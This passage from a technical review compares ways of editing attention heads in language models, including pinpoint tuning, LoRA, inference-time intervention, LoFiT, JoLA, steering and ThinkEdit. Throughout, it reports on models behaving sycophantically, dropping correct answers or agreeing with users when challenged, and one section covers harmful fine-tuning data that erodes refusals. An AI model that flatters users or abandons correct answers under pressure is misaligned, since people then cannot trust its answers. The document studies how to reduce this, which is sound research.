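| LoRA, chosen heads only | 86.33 | 86.21 | 66.72 | 36.92 |

LoRA on the whole network, which involved no search for heads, preserved general ability at least as well as pinpoint tuning did. At rank 16, even updating every matrix in every layer trains only about 63 million parameters, so LoRA also makes a small change, though it spreads that change across the network. Pinpoint tuning's good scores on GSM8K and StrategyQA are therefore no evidence that the choice of heads protects general ability.

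The choice may still matter for sycophancy. Restricting LoRA to the 64 heads raised truthfulness from 79.66% to 86.21% and confidence by 16 points. This is the paper's cleanest comparison because both versions use LoRA. It shows that concentrating the update on these heads helps, but other heads may also be suitable, since 64 randomly chosen heads achieved much of the improvement, as a later section describes.

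DARE starts from the fully fine-tuned model and discards a random share of its weight changes. Chen and colleagues discarded 98.71%, which left as many changed weights as in pinpoint tuning, and multiplied the remaining changes by 77.5 to compensate. General ability stayed about as low as after full fine-tuning, which they took as evidence that selective tuning has to identify the relevant modules first. But the multiplication is meant to preserve the average effect of the full update, so DARE should reproduce the fully tuned model, including its loss of general ability. The result shows that the number of changed weights is a poor measure of an edit's size, but leaves open what would happen if someone trained only a random 1.3% of the weights from the start.

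The LoRA comparison would be more informative if both methods trained the same number of parameters. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) makes such a comparison for a 10-billion-parameter model that predicts video and robot actions. Its head-level method trains 113.3 million parameters in 72 heads, and the LoRA baseline trains 113.5 million at rank 77.

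Chen and colleagues tested prompting, which changes no weights, by putting examples of the desired behaviour into the prompt. They concluded that this did not reduce sycophancy. Their results support that conclusion for Llama-2-13B, where truthfulness stayed at about 19%, but not for Qwen-14B. Qwen-14B's truthfulness rose from 43.41% to 76.80%, and its accuracy after the challenge rose from 38.03% to 54.05%, close to the 55.18% that pinpoint tuning achieved. Its confidence fell to 7.22%, meaning that it still apologised almost every time, though it usually kept its answer.

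### Was full fine-tuning a fair baseline?

Some of the damage from full fine-tuning is suspiciously large. Mistral-7B fell from 65.76% to 8.21% on StrategyQA, and Llama-2-70B fell from 37.80% to 8.93% on HumanEval. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so even a model that could not reason could get about half of them right by guessing. A score of 8% suggests that Mistral-7B mostly stopped giving answers in a form the scoring could recognise. That is real damage, but gentler training might have avoided it.

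Results at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, support the same conclusion. For full fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues used a peak rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ on Llama-2 and Mistral, but only $5 \times 10^{-7}$ on Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B. At the lower rate, full fine-tuning did hardly any harm, as no general-ability score in the two Qwen models fell by more than 0.76 points, and truthfulness still exceeded 81%. Pinpoint tuning lowered their GSM8K scores slightly more, by 1.52 and 1.36 points, compared with 0.76 and 0.15 for full fine-tuning. In the Qwen models, the KL divergence after full fine-tuning was about twice that after pinpoint tuning, compared with 18 times in Llama-2-13B.

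Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's own training made it more robust. The tenfold lower learning rate is at least as plausible an explanation, and their experiments don't separate the two because they changed the model family and the rate together. They say they chose their settings by a standard sweep, but not how they weighed sycophancy against general ability. In the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters), the two methods differed by less than 2 points on every measure of sycophancy and general ability.

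The effect of full fine-tuning also depends strongly on the learning rate in another setting. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, mostly from GSM8K, with 10% harmful material mixed in. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 47.7% at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, 64.7% at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and 8.7% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. A researcher who tested only the highest rate would conclude that fine-tuning destroys mathematical ability, even though most of the training examples were mathematics problems.

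A careful comparison therefore adjusts the learning rate for each method. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks heads by the size of their gradients before training, then trains only the top half by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying example answers. This often matched or beat training all heads or the whole model. The paper also tested larger learning rates, which improved some of the alternatives but generally did not close the gap. The result supports selecting heads, though half of all heads is a much larger edit than Chen and colleagues' 4%, and the paper measured performance on the trained task.

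### Transfer to other prompts and other forms of sycophancy

Chen and colleagues tested whether the tuned model would also stop agreeing with users' opinions. They used survey questions on language-processing research, philosophy and politics, in which the user states a view before the model chooses an answer. Llama-2-13B agreed with the user in 83.46% of cases before training, 81.29% after pinpoint tuning and 80.73% after full fine-tuning. They present this as a sign of generalisation, but a drop of 2 points is small compared with the 68-point gain in truthfulness. This suggests that both methods mainly taught the model how to respond to "Are you sure?".

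O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, found even less transfer in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. As a baseline, they tuned 48 heads, nearly a quarter of the 208 in the smaller model. None of the three survey scores moved by more than 1.5 points in either model.

Their own method trains about 3% of the MLP neurons instead. A sparse autoencoder first re-expresses the model's internal activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They train a linear probe on these features to distinguish sycophantic from other responses, then translate the probe's weights back into the model's own coordinates to score each neuron. Finally, they update only the weights of the highest-scoring neurons, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model.

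| Rate of agreement with the user | Original | 48 heads | About 3% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, language-processing research | 91.26 | 89.81 | 50.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, philosophy | 90.35 | 90.41 | 50.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, politics | 50.22 | 50.12 | 79.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B, language-processing research | 98.59 | 98.69 | 83.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B, philosophy | 98.71 | 99.34 | 60.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B, politics | 74.20 | 73.95 | 86.13 |

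Neuron tuning clearly changed the models more, but it is hard to say that it fixed the problem. Agreement on political questions rose by 29 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The two scores near 50% are also what a model would get by picking between the two answers at random. O'Brien and colleagues did not test general abilities, and they warn that training so few neurons can easily go too far and make the model forget what it knew.

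The comparison also does not show that neurons are a better target than heads, because the training data differed. The head-tuned models learned from dialogues in which a user doubts an answer, while the neuron-tuned models learned from prompts in which the user states a false belief, which is closer to the surveys. A fair comparison would train both sets of weights on the same data.

Mytsyk and colleagues came closer to such a test in August 2026. They used SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face, and 1,000 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's opinion favouring the wrong answer. They scored all 576 heads by path patching and tuned the top 32 with rank-8 LoRA updates to the query and output slices. Zeroing those 32 heads lowered the sycophantic answer's share of the logits to 0.43, while zeroing 32 random heads left it at 0.59, which suggests that the ranking found heads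 that matter for the behaviour.

They then evaluated the tuned model on 100 held-out questions under two system prompts. The prompt used in training asks only for true or false, while the other also asks the model to predict what percentage of people would answer "true". The flip rate is the share of questions on which adding the user's opinion changes the model's answer.

| SmolLM3-3B | Flip rate | Accuracy with opinion | Accuracy without |
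|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt, original | 0.24 | 77 | 97 |
| Training prompt, 32 heads tuned | 0.03 | 96 | 99 |
| Training prompt, all heads tuned | 0.01 | 99 | 98 |
| Other prompt, original | 0.27 | 73 | 91 |
| Other prompt, 32 heads tuned | 0.19 | 61 | 76 |
| Other prompt, all heads tuned | 0.02 | 95 | 97 |

Pinpoint tuning worked very well under the training prompt. Under the other prompt, the fall in the flip rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and accuracy dropped by 12 points when the user's opinion was included and by 15 when it was not. Every answer after tuning was readable, so formatting does not explain the drop.

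The rows for all heads come from a different baseline, an earlier method that trains on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion does not affect the right answer. Mytsyk and colleagues trained this baseline on the same 1,600 examples, with LoRA updates of the same rank across all heads. Almost all of its improvement carried over to the other prompt. They conclude that tuning only 32 heads on a single instruction format produces behaviour that does not transfer.

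That is a serious objection to the idea that narrower edits are safer, though it rests on one run per method and 100 questions. The learning rate for the 32 heads was also twice as high, and the updates left out the keys and values. Chen and colleagues trained on several wordings of the challenge and on four datasets, which may have protected their models from this problem, but they did not test a change of system prompt.

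### Newer models and groups of heads

Hara, Yoshimaru and Hatano (原, 吉丸 and 波多野, 2026) of Doshisha University in Japan most directly challenge the claim that tuning only selected heads does little harm to general capability. Their paper on reducing sycophancy by intervening on groups of heads, *Attention Head 間の共有構造を考慮したグループ単位の介入による LLM の迎合現象抑制*, applies pinpoint tuning to newer models that use grouped-query attention. They argue that heads which share keys and values also work together to produce sycophantic replies, so ranking heads one by one misses part of the mechanism.

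The evidence is the kurtosis of the path-patching scores, which is high when a few extreme values stand out from the rest. It was 670 in Llama-2-7B, where heads don't share keys or values, but 85 in Mistral-7B, 72 in Llama-3-8B and 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The effects were spread more evenly in the newer models. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that grouped-query attention is the cause.

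Their alternative applies path patching to each sharing group as a whole and trains the highest-scoring groups. With about 4% of heads trained in both cases, the results were:

| Model | Measure | Original | Single heads | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Truthfulness | 49.76 | 71.51 | 76.84 |
| | GSM8K | 77.33 | 54.28 | 48.22 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | Truthfulness | 61.29 | 77.23 | 82.09 |
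| | GSM8K | 49.20 | 24.18 | 28.13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Truthfulness | 86.70 | 81.03 | 82.99 |
| | GSM8K | 87.49 | 87.26 | 87.72 |

Groups of heads gave higher truthfulness than single heads in all three models. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, however, both methods lowered GSM8K scores by 21 to 29 points, far more than any model lost from full fine-tuning in Chen and colleagues' experiments. HumanEval scores fell by 3 to 6 points in the same two models. Qwen-2.5-7B kept its mathematical ability but became slightly more sycophantic after training. It already kept 87% of its right answers, so it had little room to improve.

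The Mistral result is especially hard to reconcile with the original claim, because Chen and colleagues had tuned the previous version of the same model and found a gain of 1.14 points on GSM8K. The Doshisha group reports following their settings, but the data differed. The group describes dialogues where the user wrongly disputes a correct answer and does not mention any that end in a correction. It is unknown whether this difference caused the losses. Neither a high starting score nor evenly spread effects can explain them, because Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest score and the most even spread but lost nothing in mathematics.

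As the share of trained heads rose from 2% to 4% and then 8%, truthfulness tended to rise and general ability to fall. At 8%, Qwen-2.5-7B scored much lower on StrategyQA and HumanEval. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, single-head tuning lowered the GSM8K score by 7 points and group tuning lowered it by 13. 原 and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer heads may use the same ones for sycophancy and for general tasks. They included no full fine-tuning or LoRA baseline, so their results show that pinpoint tuning can reduce general ability, but not whether the alternatives would have reduced it more.

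### Penalising heads during training

Head-level information can also guide training without freezing any weights. Liu and colleagues' method, Surgery, updates every weight and adds a penalty on what the heads attend to. It addresses a different problem, which arises when a company lets customers fine-tune its model. The customers' data may contain harmful examples, which weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

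The penalty uses attention sinks. Many heads place much of their attention on a single token, usually the first, that contributes little meaning. Liu and colleagues define a head's sink value $\alpha_h$ as the average attention that the other tokens give to this one. They compare it on harmful requests followed by harmful answers ($X_m$) and harmful requests followed by refusals ($X_r$):

$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_m) - \alpha_h(X_r)$$

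About half of the heads have a positive difference. Training minimises the ordinary loss $f(w)$ plus the average of the positive differences over all heads $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\min_w \; f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max(0, d_h)$$

The penalty selects heads automatically and keeps updating the selection. A head adds to the penalty only while its difference is positive, and $\lambda$, usually set to 300, controls the penalty's strength.

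After ordinary fine-tuning on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of harmful requests. With Surgery, it did so for 8.9%, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 68.5% instead of 64.7%. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 27.3% to 8.2% in Gemma-2-9B and to 11.3% in Qwen-2.5-14B. GSM8K was the training task, so these scores show that the model could still learn but are little evidence of its other abilities. The method is also sensitive to the learning rate. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, unsafe answers rose to 23.3% and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 6.2%.

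After training, more than 96% of heads had moved towards negative differences, so the penalty changed the attention patterns it targeted. The evidence that these patterns cause harmful answers is weaker. Liu and colleagues tested this by zeroing heads, but they contradict themselves about the result. They write in their summary that disabling heads with a positive difference makes the model less harmful, and in their account of the same experiment that harmfulness increased.

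## Adding a constant vector to a head's output

Pinpoint tuning changes how a head responds to each text. A much smaller edit leaves the head's weights unchanged and adds the same vector, called an offset, to its output every time.

### An offset is a bias

Because the output matrix is linear, an offset $b_h$ on head $h$ adds one fixed vector, $b_h W_O^h$, to the residual stream at every position. If several heads in a layer have offsets, their fixed vectors add up to a single one:

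$$\beta = \sum_{h \in S} b_h W_O^h$$

where $S$ is the set of edited heads in that layer. Storing $\beta$ as a bias on the layer's output matrix gives exactly the same model, and the only extra computation is one vector addition per layer. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, pointed this out and released a version of Llama-2-7B with the edit stored in this way.

A weight edit works differently. Changing $W_O^h$ to $W_O^h + \Delta$ adds $z_h \Delta$ to the stream, which varies with what the head has gathered from the text. An offset cannot push harder when a user is wrong than when the user is right. Later layers may still respond differently in the two cases, because the rest of the stream differs. (A later section describes a tiny gradient-based weight edit that in practice acts as a constant.)

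The formula for $\beta$ also shows that once the vectors are added up, it makes no difference which head each came from. The choice of heads only determines which layers receive a vector and which directions that vector can take. In Llama-2-7B, an offset to one head can change the 4,096-dimensional residual stream only within a 128-dimensional subspace, while offsets to all 32 heads of a layer can generally change it in any direction. Head offsets are therefore a restricted form of residual-stream steering, in which researchers add a vector directly to the stream.

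Adding the same vector to a head's values at every position adds that vector to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives this for steering vectors, ignoring the normalisation step before the attention block. Adding a constant vector to the queries changes where the head attends. *BEFT* (2025) found that, in BERT, training the value biases gave higher accuracy than training the query biases, especially with little data.

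### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues wanted language models to repeat fewer common misconceptions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, and trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-7B to separate true answers from false ones. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy, while many others did no better than chance. During generation they shifted the heads with the most accurate probes:

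$$z_h \leftarrow z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is a unit vector in the truthful direction, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is a strength shared by all chosen heads. A parameter sweep led to using 48 of the model's 1,024 heads and a strength of 15.

They compared several choices of $\theta_h$, each at its own best strength. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, expressed as a percentage. Cross-entropy is the average loss on web text.

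| Direction | Score | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random | 31.2 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mean of true minus mean of false | 42.3 | 2.41 | 0.27 |

The difference of means worked best, but it also moved the model furthest from its original behaviour on ordinary text. When Li and colleagues shifted all heads instead of a selection, the best score was 35.4 with a divergence of 0.08. Selecting heads let them apply larger shifts before the answers deteriorated.

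The score includes informativeness because a model can be truthful by answering "I have no comment" every time. As the strength increased, the score rose at first, then fell as the model declined to answer more and more questions. In Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5 to 74.0, which implies that informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. The cross-entropy figures imply that Vicuna's perplexity on web text rose from about 14 to 29.

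These side effects are large for a method described as minimally invasive. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the divergence was 0.40 after inference-time intervention and 0.01 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had an advantage because it alternated between TruthfulQA and the kind of web text used to measure the divergence. Still, the intervention's few dozen offsets changed the model's output on ordinary text far more than fine-tuning did, even though fine-tuning changed every weight. The intervention scored higher than fine-tuning on TruthfulQA (43.5 against 36.1), but putting example answers in the prompt scored 49.5 without editing the model.

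The same offsets made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting ordinary text but better at picking the right option on two knowledge tests. Its accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

### How LoFiT trains its offsets

Inference-time intervention computes its offsets from averages and never checks, except through the choice of strength, whether they improve the answers. LoFiT trains them. Yin and colleagues freeze all the model's weights and proceed in two steps:

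1. Give every head a scale vector $A_h$, so that its output becomes $(1 + A_h) \odot z_h$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Train these vectors on the task, with an L1 penalty (a charge proportional to the absolute size of each entry) that keeps most of them small. Rank the heads by the norm of $A_h$ and keep the top 3% to 10%.
2. Discard the scale vectors. Give each remaining head an offset $b_h$ that starts close to zero, and train the offsets on the same examples.

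Yin and colleagues also tried selecting heads by training offsets on all of them and keeping the heads with the largest offsets, but on average this worked less well than selecting them by scaling. They suspect that scaling overfits less during selection because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces.

For Llama-2-7B at the 10% setting, the final edit has

$$96 \times 128 = 12{,}288$$

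parameters. Their LoRA baseline, at rank 8 on the query and value matrices, has 4.19 million, or about 340 times as many. The discarded scale vectors add another 131,072 during training, and even with those included LoFiT trains only about 3% as many parameters as LoRA.

Each task used at most 500 training examples. In MQuAKE, the model must reason from a made-up fact in the prompt, and in CLUTRR, it must work out how two people in a story are related. The TruthfulQA column gives the share of questions on which the model ranks the one true answer first. All figures are for Llama-2-7B.

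| Method | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.4 | 18.9 | 64.7 |
| Inference-time intervention, 32 heads | 33.4 | 34.5 | 68.2 |
| LoFiT, 32 heads | 58.1 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| LoFiT, 96 heads | 56.3 | 73.7 | 92.0 |
| LoRA | 52.6 | 75.0 | 91.1 |

Training the offsets made far more difference than increasing the number of heads from 32 to 96. LoFiT roughly matched LoRA on these tasks and did better on MQuAKE and CLUTRR with 100 examples or fewer. On four tests of common sense, reading and arithmetic, LoFiT averaged 60.7% and LoRA averaged 62.0%.

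A constant offset may help with reasoning about a particular story partly because of the words it favours. When Yin and colleagues translated some of the CLUTRR offsets into vocabulary, the top words included "father", "cousin" and "ancest". Adding such a vector makes family words more likely after any text, which suits CLUTRR, where every answer is a family relation. The unedited layers still have to determine which relation is correct. Some of the gain probably comes from the base model learning what form of answer the task requires.

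### What LoFiT does to other abilities

Yin and colleagues looked for side effects by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA and testing it on other questions without further training. RED, another small edit, trains scales and biases throughout the network without selecting heads.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
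| Inference-time intervention | 40.0 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
| RED | 54.0 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 51.3 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| LoFiT | 54.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |

LoFiT had the largest gain on TruthfulQA and lost nothing on the other three tests. LoRA lost 3 points on TriviaQA but did slightly better on MMLU. Inference-time intervention had the smallest gain and lost about 2 to 4 points on each of the other three, the reverse of what Li and colleagues had found on the original LLaMA-7B. The two groups used different models, so how much the same method lowers other scores may depend on whether the model has already had chat training.

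The number of trained parameters cannot explain these differences. RED trains 262,000, a sixteenth of LoRA's total, yet its MMLU score fell by 5 points. The result supports LoFiT's combination of selected heads and trained offsets, but only for factual multiple-choice questions, which are close to the training task. Yin and colleagues did not test mathematics, programming or perplexity after this training.

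Methods that make a model more truthful can also make its free-form answers less informative, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. GPT-4 judged the base Llama-2-7B's answers to TruthfulQA questions before and after each method was applied. LoFiT raised the share of truthful answers from 35.7% to 67.2% but lowered the share of informative ones from 92.7% to 87.5%. LoRA reached 64.3% and 88.0%, and inference-time intervention 52.3% and 81.4%. RED's answers stayed the most informative, at 91.4%, with nearly the same truthfulness as LoFiT's. Asked where fortune cookies come from, the unedited model named Japan, while the LoFiT model described the cookie and said its exact origin is unclear. The LoFiT answer matches the reference, but training on many such references also teaches a model to hedge.

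LoFiT did much worse as a baseline on newer models in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025). With 200 training examples per task, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 40.0% to 27.8%. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised MMLU-Pro accuracy from 37.2% to 43.1% but lowered accuracy on common-sense questions from 78.7% to 69.9%. LoFiT had been trained on these tasks, so the losses show that the edit failed on the tasks it was meant to improve.

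Their own method, JoLA, learns the selection and the edit together:

$$z_h \leftarrow (1 + g_m m_h) \odot z_h + g_a a_h$$

Each head has its own pair of gates, $g_m$ and $g_a$, with values between 0 and 1. A penalty closes most gates, and a head with both gates closed stays unchanged. JoLA scored 47.0% on MMLU-Pro with Llama-3.1-8B and 51.6% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 42.1% and 46.2% for LoRA. When Lai and colleagues tested the two operations separately, offsets consistently helped more than scaling.

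They averaged each method's results over five hyperparameter settings, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning. By contrast, Yin and colleagues had searched for a good learning rate on every task. LoFiT may therefore perform better than these figures suggest, but someone with 200 examples and little time for tuning could easily make the model worse.

### Steering against sycophancy

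Genadi and colleagues applied the inference-time intervention formula to sycophancy, using a negative strength to push outputs away from the direction that predicts sycophantic answers. Steering heads worked better than steering MLPs or the residual stream, even though probes on both were accurate. A residual-stream probe at layer 15 of Gemma-3-4B reached 99.6%. Among the heads, only a small group in the middle layers had accurate probes, and these were the ones to steer.

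The reversal rate is the share of correct first answers that become wrong after the user objects. The last two columns give accuracy before any objection.

| Edit | Reversals, Gemma-3-4B | Reversals, Llama-3.2-3B | First answer, Gemma | First answer, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 | 62.8 | 58.5 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
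| Heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 | 51.8 | 52.4 |

The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. If so, reversals fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84 in Llama, but only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90 in Gemma. The drop of four in Gemma could easily be due to chance. In Llama, even a random direction produced a third of the improvement.

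Gemma's accuracy after the objection still rose by 11 points, and more than half of that gain came from correcting more of its wrong first answers. By the same arithmetic, it corrected about 39% of them, up from 24%. In Llama the proportion changed little, from 25% to 22%. Pinpoint tuning, by contrast, had sharply reduced such corrections in Llama-2-13B. Steering does not seem to have simply made these models keep their first answers, right or wrong, although the samples are small.

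A repeat of the experiment on another split of TruthfulQA, with another model judging the answers, gave less stable results. Accuracy after the objection rose by 9.7 points in Gemma but by only 3.6 in Llama, down from 12 in the main experiment.

Genadi and colleagues tested transfer by reusing the offsets from TruthfulQA and measuring reversals on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. In Gemma, the reversal rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU and from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC. In Llama, it fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC, though the system prompt did slightly better than steering on MMLU, at 58.3%. The target behaviour transfers to some extent, but the comparison covers only reversals, so it doesn't measure whether the model still knows as much.

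The measured side effects were mild at moderate strengths. First-answer accuracy stayed fairly stable across most settings, while the KL divergence grew with steering strength in either direction. Steering MLPs was riskier. Steering four MLP layers of Llama at once lowered first-answer accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5%, and steering several layers often produced repetitive or incoherent text. The steered Gemma often kept its apologetic tone. In one example, it generated "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and then gave the right answer. The study did not cover writing style or other kinds of behaviour.

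Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing the attention these heads pay to the user's disagreement. An offset is added after the head has computed its attention weights, so it cannot do this directly and could only change attention in later layers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, found that among later components, steering vectors mainly affect attention values, MLPs and the final output.

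The advantage of editing heads over editing the residual stream also needs a different explanation, since an offset on a head is itself a vector added to the residual stream. The head edits spread many small vectors over several layers, while the residual-stream edit added one vector at one layer. A fairer test would sum the head offsets in each layer and compare the sums with residual-stream vectors of the same size in the same layers.

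They also compared their direction with the truthful direction from inference-time intervention. Steering towards truth improved both the first and second answers but left the reversal rate about the same. About a third of the top 32 heads were on both lists, so heads found for honesty would be a poor substitute for heads found for sycophancy.

### When a readable direction does not help

Adding a constant vector may not work for some behaviours. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers to reach a target, writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. Near the end of a solution, probes separated successful attempts from failed ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The directions separating them were most consistent in the attention heads.

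Adding those directions to the heads did not make the model better at the puzzle. In the best case, steering fixed 5 of 256 problems and broke 3. Steering all 22 available heads along the probe directions fixed 3 and broke 7. Training vectors directly to make correct answers more likely, which is close to what LoFiT does, gave no consistent gain either. The model is tiny and the task artificial, but the result makes sense because the right next step depends on the numbers in the puzzle, and a fixed offset cannot favour multiplication in one puzzle and subtraction in another.

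Where adding a constant vector works, a prompt may work just as well. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, most of which edit the residual stream at a single layer, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Any steering method that made the model express a target concept more strongly than a written instruction did also caused more side effects. These side effects generally grew with the strength of the edit, and were worse when prompts were in a language the researchers had not used to build the edit. Trained interventions tended to balance concept expression against side effects better than those computed without training. This agrees with LoFiT's advantage over inference-time intervention, although Yang and colleagues tested neither.

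## Low-rank changes to a head's weight matrices

The effect of editing a head's output matrix depends on the text, unlike the effect of an offset. The simplest such edit removes one direction from the head's output and needs no training.

### Removing a direction

Let $u$ be a row vector of length one that marks the direction to remove. The amount of any other row vector $w$ along $u$ is the number $w u^\top$. Subtracting that amount gives

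$$w - (w u^\top)\,u = w\,(I - u^\top u)$$

which has no component along $u$, because $u u^\top = 1$.

Let $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $w = (1, 2, 3)$. The component of $w$ along $u$ is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 0) from $w$ leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 3). The result's component along $u$ is −0.32 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0, and its third entry is unchanged because $u$'s third entry is zero.

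A head's slice $W_O^h$ has one row for each entry of $z_h$, and the head's output is a weighted sum of those rows. If no row has a component along $u$, no sum of rows has one either. Applying the projection to every row therefore removes $u$ from everything the head can write, whatever the text. A factor $\lambda$ sets the strength:

$$W_O^h \leftarrow W_O^h\,(I - \lambda\, u^\top u)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes each row's component along the direction. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the row (1, 2, 3) becomes (0.34, 1.12, 3), and its component falls from 2.2 to 1.1. At $\lambda = 2$, the component changes sign.

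If an editor removes the same $u$ from several heads in a layer, the combined weight change still has rank one. The change to each head's slice is a column times the row $u$, and stacking the slices gives one taller column times the same row.

The damage from removing $u$ depends on what else the head writes along it, which matters most when one head serves several behaviours. If the head's other directions were random relative to $u$, the damage would probably be small. Two random directions in a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so removing one takes away only about 0.02% of the other's squared length. But the directions a model uses for related purposes can lie much closer together, and at a cosine of 0.5 the loss is a quarter.

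The edit also removes the head's output along both $u$ and $-u$, since the two give the same matrix. A head that pushes the model towards short reasoning on some texts and long reasoning on others loses both effects. Unedited heads and MLPs can still write along $u$.

### ThinkEdit

Sun and colleagues applied this projection to three Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, these models' accuracy was about 20% lower when their reasoning was very short. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to reason briefly about easy problems.

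Sun and colleagues built the edit in four steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set. Put answers with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning in one group and answers with fewer than 100 in another.
2. Run each problem and its reasoning through the model, and average the residual stream after the attention block over the reasoning tokens, then over each group. The difference between the long and short averages is the length direction $v_\ell$ of layer $\ell$.
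3. Give each head a projection score, as described earlier, from its average contribution on the short answers and the unit vector along $-v_\ell$, which points towards short reasoning.
4. Take the 2% of heads with the highest scores and project their layer's length direction out of their output slices at full strength.

Before editing any weights, they checked that the directions control reasoning length by adding small multiples of them to the residual stream in every layer. Steering towards short reasoning shortened the answers and lowered accuracy in all three models. Steering towards long reasoning raised accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems by about 10% in the 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it by about 10% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning did not reliably help on the hardest MATH problems. When they steered one layer at a time, the effect was largest in the middle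 layers, which also contained most of the high-scoring heads.

The evidence for the direction is therefore causal, but the only evidence for the individual heads is a projection score computed from short answers alone.

For each test, they ran the original and edited models ten times and averaged the accuracy, in per cent:

| Test | 1.5B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.15 → 83.34 | 82.26 → 88.97 | 90.80 → 93.50 |
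| Elementary mathematics from MMLU | 68.52 → 86.24 | 96.01 → 96.08 | 95.08 → 96.53 |
| MATH, easiest level | 93.00 → 93.89 | 93.46 → 94.12 | 96.32 → 96.50 |
| MATH, hardest level | 75.48 → 74.94 | 85.49 → 85.91 | 90.25 → 91.15 |
| MATH-500, a mixed selection | 82.22 → 82.74 | 87.26 → 87.60 | 91.48 → 91.78 |

The clearest gains are on GSM8K, where all three models improved by more than the variation between runs. The changes on the harder tests are small, and the smallest model did slightly worse on the hardest level of MATH.

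The reported average gain of 2.43 points is the mean of the 15 comparisons in the table. Nearly half of it comes from one comparison, the smallest model's 18-point gain on elementary mathematics, and the other 14 average 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues read the answers and found that the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format and wrote its answer directly. The edited model followed the format more often, so part of the 18-point gain reflects better instruction-following rather than better mathematics.

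They also compared the shortest 5% of answers before and after the edit, and found an average gain of 5.44 points. On the hardest level of MATH, the 8B model's accuracy on these answers rose from 78.64% to 95.61%. The edit changes which answers are among the shortest 5%, so the before and after figures cover different questions.

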